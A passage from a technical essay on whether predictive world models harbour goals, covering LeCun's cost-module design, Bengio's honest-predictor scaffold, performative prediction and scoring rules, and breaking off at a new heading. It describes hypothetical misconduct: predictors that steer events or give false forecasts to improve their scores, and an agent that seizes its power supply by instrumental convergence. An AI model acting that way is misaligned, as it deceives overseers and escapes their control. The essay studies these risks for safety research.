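When the cart's target changed from 2 to −2, the planner sent the cart left using the same predictor. The predictor can't have contained a goal of moving the cart right, because that goal would have somehow interfered with reaching the new target. The same test works for larger systems such as V-JEPA 2-AC, whose operators can replace the goal photograph.

But passing this test doesn't prove that a predictor is neutral. Suppose a predictor slightly overestimates moves to the right, predicting 1.01 places for the command +1, and is otherwise correct. The cart still moves toward the target whether it is at 2 or −2. Now put charging points at both 2 and −2, and let the cost be the squared distance to the nearer one. The two directions are equally good, but the predicted cost is 0.9801 for going right and 1 for going left, so the predictor's small error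 makes the planner go right every time.

However, the slant doesn't have to be a goal. If the charging points are at 1 and −1, the same error makes the right-hand one look slightly worse, because the predicted position overshoots it, so the planner now goes left. A predictor with the goal of bringing the cart to the right would have changed its errors to suit the new layout.

### Agents contain predictors

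*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a connection in the other direction, from agent to predictor. Any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has an accurate predictor encoded in its behaviour, even if nobody built one into it.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and the agent sees the state completely. The agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and the length of the longest list is its depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

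P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

This is the regret bound, where δ is the agent's permitted shortfall. Richens and colleagues then show how to compute an estimate P̂ of the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, using only the agent's choices. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the cart's wheels slip, and the command +1 moves it from 0 to 1 only 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, and the agent's first step shows which one it is betting on. It can step left, then try +1 from position 0 ten times and reach position 1 at most r times. Or it can step right, then make the same ten attempts and reach position 1 more than r times.

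The experimenter repeats this with increasing values of r. At r = 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65% chance of coming true. At r = 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches bets at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. Doing the same for every state, action and next state recovers the whole predictor. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error bound depends on δ.

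Deeper goals allow more attempts and so a finer estimate. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.02 at depth 10,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state without encoding anything about the probabilities. To reach position 1 in one step, the agent only needs to know that +1 is the best command, whether it works 60% or 90% of the time.

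A further experiment tested the recovery method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the average error of the recovered predictor still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof mainly test whether the agent can judge which of two events is more likely, and hardly test whether it can move around intelligently. This makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests, because an agent that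 reliably picks the better of two bets on any transition must have information about the odds. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, such as winning at Go.

### Why the converse doesn't follow

The fact that agents contain world models doesn't imply that a world model contains an agent. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so a model alone doesn't determine either a goal or a policy.

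For example, a cart on a rail with five positions and three possible moves has 3⁵ = 243 policies that assign one move to each position. The predictor, s′ = s + a, is the same for all of them. Some policies take the cart to the right-hand end, some take it to the left-hand end, and many make it shuttle back and forth. Someone who has the predictor can work out the best policy for any objective they choose, but the predictor gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

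The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the policy. Similarly, a predictor that could supply the information for a plan need not be making one. A particular trained network may still contain both a predictor and something with a goal, but its accuracy as a predictor is no evidence of a goal.

### Is the complete system safe?

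LeCun wants to build the complete agent, and argues that its explicit cost is what makes it safe. His slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as LeCun (2024) puts it. The more recent LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, shows how. A task cost scores the final predicted state, and guardrail costs score every state on the way there:

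total = C_task(s_T) + G(s₁) + … + G(s_T)

In February 2026 LeCun defended this approach against Bengio's in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that large language models are unsafe precisely because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite" of Bengio's plan, namely systems that "by construction" can only fulfil the goals people give them and must obey safety guardrails.

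The cart example supports part of this argument. If the designers add a penalty of 100 for any position above 1, the total for +1, +1 rises from 1 to 101, so the planner chooses +1, 0 instead and the cart stops at 1. This requires no training on examples of stopping, and the penalty would work just as well with a new target. Fine-tuning a policy to stop at 1 would not ensure that it also stopped there in unfamiliar cases.

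But the planner minimises the cost of predicted states. If the real wheels roll twice as far as predicted, the cart ends up at 2, on the wrong side of the guardrail, although every predicted state was allowed. "By construction" therefore applies to the plan, and whether it also applies to the world depends on how accurate the predictor is and whether the cost includes everything that matters. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost, for example, would not change if the arm knocked over something outside the goal photograph.

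Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module so that a highly capable agent would be controllable or care about people. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that an agent that wants to keep its battery charged, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to get control of its power supply. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms wouldn't help much, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

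LeCun also wants social terms in the cost. Telecomlive's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with ‘Godfather of AI’* (2025) reports that he endorsed a call by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, to build empathy and submission to humans into AI systems. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would do this. The engineer could pay people to score video frames by whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot, train a network to reproduce their scores, and freeze it inside the cost module. But the network might give an excellent score to a room full of people who are strapped to beds, kept on heroin and thanking the robot for each dose.

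More careful labelling might rule out that particular case. Byrnes worries more generally that a planner searching for low-cost plans will tend to find situations in which the learned cost is wrong. The critic, which estimates future costs, has the same weakness. An agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in the critic's training data, and the plans that look best may be those the critic misjudges most. The predictor's errors also matter, even if they are random, because a planner that compares thousands of candidates will favour those whose results the predictor wrongly makes attractive.

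Others are more hopeful about LeCun's design. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes raises. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning makes an agent easier to inspect, because engineers could check a plan for catastrophic predicted states before the agent carries it out, though they would need to understand how the model represents states internally. The post also notes that LeCun leaves the guardrail terms unspecified. In the discussion below it, Byrnes says he is moderately optimistic that the world model can remain just a world model. His objection to LeCun concerns the cost module, and would apply even if the predictor had no goals.

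How serious the objection is depends on what the agent is for. An engineer controlling an industrial boiler can write down a maximum temperature and pressure, and a planner that stays within those limits improves safety. Byrnes is concerned with agents that could do scientific research as well as people can. For those, LeCun has proposed where to put the guardrails but hasn't said what they should be.

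### Building on a predictor without goals

Under Bengio's approach, too, the complete system can be an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that its training method is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But the paper states that these guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and it does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. Separating prediction from choice makes it clear which part of a system supplies the goal, but the system still has a goal once someone adds that part.

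Their plan is to put any agency the system needs into ordinary program code, called a scaffold, which people can read and audit. The scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer or takes an action, it gets two estimates from the predictor: the probability of a specified harm if it goes ahead, p₁, and the probability if it abstains, p₀. It holds back if

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

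where α is a threshold set by the designers. If going ahead would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes to install a software patch, and argues that the predictor's estimate should be only one safeguard among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

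This guardrail only vetoes actions, whereas LeCun's cost module also determines what the agent pursues. But a small change turns the guardrail into a planner with a constraint. The scaffold can generate many candidate actions, discard those that fail the harm test, and take the one for which the predictor gives the highest probability of some desired result. This planner has the same weaknesses as LeCun's planner, since someone has to specify the harms, and the search will favour actions whose risks the predictor underestimates.

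Someone else could also write the loop and leave out the harm test. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from their guarantees. Anyone who can query the predictor without limit can supply their own goal and search for actions that reach it, so restricting who can send queries, and how many, would be a safety measure in its own right.

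## Does training on prediction error reward the predictor for steering events?

Someone who predicts that a cup will fall off a table can be right because the cup was about to fall anyway or because they pushed it. Training that rewards accuracy could in principle reward pushing. That depends on whether the forecast can affect the event and whether the training procedure responds to that effect.

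### Learning from recorded data

An action-conditioned predictor usually has no opportunity to steer events during training, because its training data is already recorded. Meta's team, for example, trained V-JEPA 2-AC on existing clips of a robot arm. The training program compared each output with the recorded next frame. Since the output could not change that frame, the predictor could lower the loss only by bringing its output closer to the recording.

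In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes uses "postdiction" to mean guessing something that has already happened but that the learner hasn't seen yet. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned by guessing the next word of texts that people had probably written years before. Byrnes contrasts this with a passenger who boards a train at 8:00, predicts it will arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00, and arrives at 9:15. If the passenger then works out what they should have thought at 8:00, they are learning from a prediction made while the outcome was still open. Byrnes thinks such learning is rare in both machines and brains. A model trained by postdiction can still forecast the future, because the patterns it finds in past data also apply to later events.

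A computation can also affect the computer it runs on. In a row-hammer attack, for example, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Suppose that some setting of a predictor's weights θ corrupted the memory holding its loss, making the recorded loss lower. Byrnes writes f(θ) for the loss the program is supposed to compute and F(θ) for the number that ends up in memory. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes the slope of f from the program's formulas, so it has no tendency to change θ in ways that lower only F. Trial and error keeps whichever variation gets the lowest recorded number, so it would keep the corruption and favour versions that lower F further.

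Byrnes also describes a reasoning error that could make a model's forecasts depend on their consequences even if training never rewards this. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to a dam breaking and a low probability to the capital flooding, then infers that the break would cause the flood. It should raise its probability for the flood, but it may instead lower its probability for the break. If the model also predicts how people will react to its forecast, the same error could make it avoid forecasts that would have effects it considers unlikely. Byrnes expects training to correct this error gradually, as it corrects others. He says he is only slightly optimistic that a predictor trained this way would be safe, and that he has no proof.

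### Acting on a model's guesses

A predictor influences its own training data when people act on its guesses and the results go back into training. Byrnes imagines a model that learns from a stock ticker while a group of people secretly read its guesses. When the model keeps predicting that a stock's price will rise, they decide the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices. Its predictions of a rise therefore tend to come true, while its predictions of a fall are often wrong. Each mistake changes the weights, and the model gradually stops predicting falls.

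Nothing in this process rewards the model for raising prices. Each update only moves a prediction towards the price that followed. If readers began selling whenever the model predicted a rise, the same kind of update would train it to stop predicting rises. Training makes the predictions match prices, and the higher prices are a by-product, though they could still do harm. Byrnes thinks the arrangement is probably dangerous, although every catastrophe he can think of sounds far-fetched.

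He suggests three ways to avoid the drift. Engineers can switch off learning permanently before anyone reads the guesses. They can read the guesses but keep any resulting decisions from affecting the model's data. Or they can give the model a record of the guesses they have read, so it learns that the price rose because people saw its guess and bought.

An action-conditioned predictor already has much of this last remedy built in, because the planner's decision is one of its inputs. In the cart example, a forecast can influence the cart only by influencing the planner's move. Once the move is given, the next position is s + a, regardless of the forecast. A forecast of that position could be self-fulfilling only through another channel, such as an engineer who reads the forecasts and pushes the cart by hand. But the predictor's outputs still influence which states and actions appear in the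 next batch of data.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of forecasts that change what they are about. For example, a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower whom its model considers risky, and the higher rate makes the borrower more likely to default. Let θ be the model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z, and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

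PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, with those data held fixed:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

A stable model stays the same when retrained on its own data, but an optimal model may change.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the announced probability of heads is q, and the actual probability is p = 0.6 + 0.2q. The loss is the squared error, (1 − q)² for heads and q² for tails.

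| Announced probability, q | Actual probability, p | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |
| 0.900 | 0.780 | 0.1860 |

The stable forecast is 0.75, because announcing it makes the chance of heads exactly 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.833, although it overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. Announcing a higher number biases the coin further towards heads, which makes it easier to predict. Even a forecast of 0.9, which is twelve points too high, has a lower loss than the stable forecast.

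Retraining on each new batch of flips leads to 0.75. If the model starts by announcing 0.5, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the next model announces 0.7. The following models announce 0.74, 0.748 and so on. The slope of the average loss shows why this process doesn't continue to 0.833:

slope = 2(q − p) + (1 − 2q) · dp/dq

The term 2(q − p) moves the forecast towards the coin's true probability. The other term measures how the loss changes because the forecast affects that probability, so it rewards steering. Training on a recorded batch computes only 2(q − p), since the flips in the batch are fixed. That term is zero when the forecast is 0.75, so training stops there. The steering term at that point is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so a learner that included it would keep raising its forecast until it reached 0.833.

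Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, they also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together, so steering would gain little.

Engineers may nevertheless want the optimal model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), calls it typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss, and reviews algorithms for finding it. The optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. An engineer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data that results from its use, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative model.

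The purpose of a forecast can be to influence the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. But a loss that measures only accuracy can be just as low for pupils who are certain to fail as for pupils who are certain to graduate, so anyone who wants good results from such a system has to specify them separately.

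Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper's AI that announces the probability q of a run on a bank. Readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

p = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

If the AI announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual probability would match the announcement. Retraining takes an AI that starts at 50% down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% up to 90%. A forecaster that minimised its squared error by using its announcement to influence the outcome would announce that a run was certain. The actual probability would then be 94.6% and the average loss 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate announcement of 10% or 90%.

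Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that retraining could be safer than optimising through the forecast's influence, because the resulting forecast is honest and the starting point, rather than a goal, determines which self-consistent forecast retraining reaches. Retraining removes the reward for causing a bank run, but the forecast can still cause one if the AI happens to start at 70%.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate if forecasts affect outcomes. When there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, but such rules weight errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. With three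 or more outcomes, no rule gives the same guarantee. In simulations with five outcomes and an ordinary quadratic rule, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

### When selection rewards steering

An engineer can't always tell from the loss alone whether a training procedure rewards steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether the choice of learning algorithm could make the difference. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in the data that the learner causes. An incentive is hidden if the learner doesn't respond to it. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a University of Cambridge seminar announcement for an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a system that predicts when someone wants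 coffee. After learning that the person drinks coffee in the morning, it wakes them when they try to sleep in, because this makes its prediction come true.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers in each round. Both came from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if the learner guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current average squared error but makes the other number predictable in the next round. A learner that responds only to its current error should keep guessing zero.

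The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a learner that always defects gets −1/2 point per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so learners should have defected.

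Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time. Further experiments added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, an outer loop ranks the learners by their latest performance and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed both tests, guessing above 0.5 in one and cooperating with their future selves in the other. The loss and the rewards had not changed.

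The inner and outer loops make different comparisons. Gradient descent, the inner loop, computes how a slightly different guess would have scored against the same target. The outer loop compares learners whose targets already differ because of their own earlier guesses. A learner that guessed 0.6 in the previous round now has an easier target, so it may have a lower total loss and get copied. In the coin example, the outer loop would select an announcement of 0.833 over one of 0.75, because the losses in the table include the effect of steering.

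Krueger and colleagues identified two ways in which selection could produce this result. First, an outer loop can measure performance over a longer period, which lets it capture delayed benefits. Second, selection can exploit a correlation, which they suggest is why population-based training led to cooperation even when the outer loop acted after every step. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so has a higher reward.

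They tested each explanation separately. An outer loop that maximised the total reward over several steps produced cooperation, but the same loop limited to one step did not. To test the correlation explanation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Even so, 10 of 30 learners settled on cooperating most of the time. Cooperation usually followed cooperation and defection usually followed defection, so the averages reflected the circumstances in which each action was taken, rather than only the effect of do(cooperate) or do(defect). This result depended on starting the learners in a cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, they always learned to defect.

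Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner makes the next round easier, another benefits. This reduced steering to close to the level without population-based training in both tests. It worked less well in small populations with frequent selection, where learners sometimes still cooperated in up to 20% of rounds.

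The team then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. The article it ranked first made users of that type more interested in its topic and affected how likely they were to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. The mix typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, and context swapping did not reduce it.

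The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it shows only that selection can make such drift worse. The learners in the other two tests had only one or two adjustable numbers. These experiments show that an outer loop can reward steering even when the loss measures only accuracy, but they don't show how strong the effect would be in a large predictor. The tests needed large populations and frequent selection, and a company that compared three versions of its predictor once a month would select much more weakly.

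The same problem can arise with an action-conditioned predictor. Suppose the cart's wheels slip unpredictably on the right half of the rail. A predictor whose errors led the planner to stay on the left half could have a lower average error in use than one without those errors, because it would face easier cases. Gradient descent on records from the whole rail would correct the errors, but an engineer who selected the version with the lowest error in use might preserve them.

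### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training for their honest predictor, to exclude this kind of selection altogether. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the idea with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also forecasts the results. The player can make an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly on purpose. LawZero wants training in which a predictor can never gain from such a strategy.

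The requirement is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This covers the loss, the rule for changing the weights, and the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training. Engineers may compare checkpoints on a fixed dataset, but may not choose the one that made the smallest errors after deployment.

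Suppose engineers are choosing between two checkpoints, one that announces 0.75 for the coin and another that announces 0.833. On flips recorded while the first was in use, their losses are 0.1875 and 0.1944, so the first, which is accurate, does better. If the engineers deploy each in turn and compare the losses that follow, the second does better, with a loss of 0.1833. Both comparisons use the same loss formula, but only the comparison after deployment rewards a checkpoint for influencing the coin.

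Training may still include questions about consequences. A predictor can learn to forecast what would happen if a bank announced a loss, or if the predictor itself gave a certain answer. Engineers may also record the effects of deploying the predictor, include them in a larger dataset, and train a new predictor on it. This creates a loop between successive training runs, like the one in the stock-ticker example. The new predictor can attribute the effects correctly only if the records include what the old one announced.

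Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probability of every event under the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. For example, σ might exchange heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

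for every such σ and every pair of questions it can express, where σx and σy are the rearranged versions of x and y. Since nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes the two sides of the coin, the predictor must treat them alike.

A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor Q with its questions rearranged. An objective that gave a bonus for causing heads would not be consequence-invariant, because a predictor that caused heads would get the bonus but its mirror image, which caused tails, would not. For the training process to be consequence-invariant, the probability of moving from one predictor to another must also stay the same when both are rearranged.

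Bengio and colleagues impose this condition on the training process, not on every predictor it produces. A network with random initial weights will almost certainly make lopsided errors. The condition rules out certain preferences but doesn't ensure accuracy, since both the ideal Bayesian predictor and a useless one that always answers 50% satisfy it.

Their main example is a point that moves along the whole numbers, one step to the left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the deployed predictor's forecast, but can't go below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast within that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which forecast to give. A predictor could therefore give forecasts that move the point towards a target.

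The relevant rearrangement swaps left and right. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

If the predictor forecasts 70% at position −3, for example, it must forecast 30% at position 3. To steer the point to position 5 from both, it would have to forecast more than 50% each time, which the equation rules out. More generally, it can't steer the point from every position towards any target other than zero.

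The paper states two limits. A predictor that gives 70% when the point is at −3 and 30% when it is at 3 steers the point towards zero, and it passes because zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection also depends on how many suitable rearrangements exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, which the paper doesn't analyse. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and the starting point has a random offset. This allows additional rearrangements, which rule out steering towards any particular position, including zero.

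The real world may have fewer symmetries than these examples. The definition doesn't apply to a future event that the past already determines, or to a pair of outcomes with different prior probabilities. For instance, a company keeping a predictor running and the company replacing it are unlikely to be exact mirror images. For such outcomes, most of the protection has to come from the simpler ban on selecting predictors for their effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical requirement is hard to test or certify from a predictor's behaviour. They argue that rewarding consequences would violate it, but leave its exact relationship to the simpler ban for future work.

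### Forecasting the effect of a forecast

A predictor that ignored its own influence would sometimes be badly wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that directs drivers leaving a concert to a small side road. If enough drivers follow the advice, they congest the road, and the app's prediction that it is the fastest route becomes false.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor should treat its deployed answer as an intervention. If Q̃ stands for the answer that the system releases, the predictor can estimate the probability of an event given do(Q̃ = q), which means that the system announces q. For the coin, it would estimate 0.6 + 0.2q. The scaffold around the predictor then looks for an announcement that remains correct after people have heard it:

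q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

The solution for the coin is 0.75. The predictor takes its influence into account, but training doesn't reward it for changing the coin, because no training signal passes back through the announcement.

The equation in the bank example has three solutions and doesn't determine which one to use. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria. It might select 10% because a bank run would do harm. The complete system would then be steering events, but the preference would be written in the code, not hidden in the predictor's weights. Some questions may have no solution. If drivers avoid every road forecast to be congested and fill every road forecast to be clear, neither forecast comes true. In that case, the scaffold can release the forecast with the smallest mismatch.

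This approach requires the predictor to distinguish between setting an announcement and observing one. If a well-informed forecaster announces a bank run, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If someone sets the announcement from outside, it can affect what customers do next, but it is not evidence about the bank's past. The Q-learners that cooperated with themselves failed to make a similar distinction. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data, each showing a prediction that affects the outcome and what happened as a result. Experiments would have to show how reliably a large network applies what it learned from such cases to real banks and roads.

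## What happens when the predictor's answers decide which action is taken?

Asking for a separate forecast for each action removes one way a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because the cart's next position depends on the command and not on the forecast. But the planner uses the forecasts to choose an action, and only the forecast for that action can be checked, since nobody observes where the cart would have gone under the other commands. A predictor could therefore improve its score by giving a false forecast for one action, if this led the planner to choose another action whose result is easier to predict.

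Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show what separate forecasts do achieve. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of many infections then prevents them, a forecast of few allows them, and no single forecast can be right. But "many without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. If F is the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome, the condition for this is

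P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

When it holds, a correct set of forecasts exists. It may still not be the set with the best score.

### A false forecast with a better score

Othman and Sandholm gave the standard example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Hudson works through it in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) using the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5, and action 2 with probability 0.25. The planner takes whichever action has the higher reported probability of a good outcome.

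| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.56 |

The score in the lower row is 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75. The false report of 0.2 doesn't lower the predictor's score, because the planner never takes action 1. The report for action 2 is exactly right, so anyone who checked the records would find that forecasts of 25% came true 25% of the time, even though the planner had lost half its chance of a good outcome.

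The squared error shows where the gain comes from. If the forecast is f and the true probability is p, then

expected squared error = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Honest reporting reduces (f − p)² to zero. The other term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and equals 0.25 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. A forecaster who can't affect the choice of action can't change this term, but here the reports determine the action and therefore the term.

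Hudson also describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A single forecast for them can't be accurate, and the one with the best score is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care. Suppose the unit instead asks for one forecast without extra care and one with it. Accurate forecasts of 90% and 20% lead the unit to give the extra care, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.50. If the predictor reports 90% without extra care and something higher with it, the unit withholds the care and the score rises to −0.33, because a 90% chance of death is easier to predict than an 80% chance of survival.

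Othman and Sandholm proved that other scoring rules have the same problem. They considered a decision-maker that always takes the action with the best forecast, and symmetric scoring rules, which don't give higher scores for some outcomes than for others. No such rule can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, while also making honesty strictly best for the chosen action and at least harmless for the rest. Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result that allows forecasts to influence the action in other ways. For example, if a decision-maker tends to pick the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are nearly right, even the forecast for the action it takes may score higher when false.

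### Taking every action some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve the problem by making the decision-maker choose partly at random. If it takes action a with probability d_a, it divides the score for that action by d_a. The expected total is then

Σ_a d_a × (expected score for a) / d_a = Σ_a (expected score for a)

The probabilities cancel, so each forecast counts as if the decision-maker were certain to test it. In the example, honest reporting gives a score of −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 gives −0.92 − 0.56, or −1.48. Misreporting lowers the predictor's score however rarely the decision-maker takes action 1.

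The chance of taking an action can be small, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can't be zero for any action if honesty is to be strictly best. Two forecasters who disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take must expect the same score for the same report, so no scoring rule can make each of them prefer the truth. Small chances also require large payments. If an action has a probability of one in a thousand, its score is multiplied by a thousand, and the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Hudson adds that training a network this way would take ever more data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For example, a robot would occasionally have to drive off a table to keep its predictor's forecasts about the edge honest.

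### Paying for good outcomes

A decision-maker can also give the forecaster a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. If a good outcome is worth $1 to the decision-maker and the expert owns a tenth of the proceeds, recommending action 1 earns the expert 5 cents on average and recommending action 2 earns 2.5 cents. The decision-maker can also learn how much the expert expects the outcome to be worth by selling the expert shares at a rising price. If the price per share, in dollars, always equals the number of shares the expert already owns, an expert who expects the outcome to be worth 50 cents will stop after buying half a share.

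Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scheme that secures honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling such shares. They also prove that, beyond the recommendation, such a scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. A decision-maker who wants the probability of a particular accident can't get it this way. Boeken and colleagues show how to get somewhat more information if the decision-maker knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount Δ. The decision-maker can then add an accuracy bonus of at most Δ, which is too small for the expert to gain by recommending a worse action. In the two-action example the difference is 25 cents, so a bonus of up to 20 cents would be safe.

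These schemes require someone to put a value on every outcome, which is as difficult as writing LeCun's cost module. If engineers trained the predictor on a share of the proceeds, they would reward it for good outcomes, and training would favour whichever forecasts brought those outcomes about. The predictor's training would then include the goal that LeCun's design keeps in a separate module.

### Scoring predictors against each other

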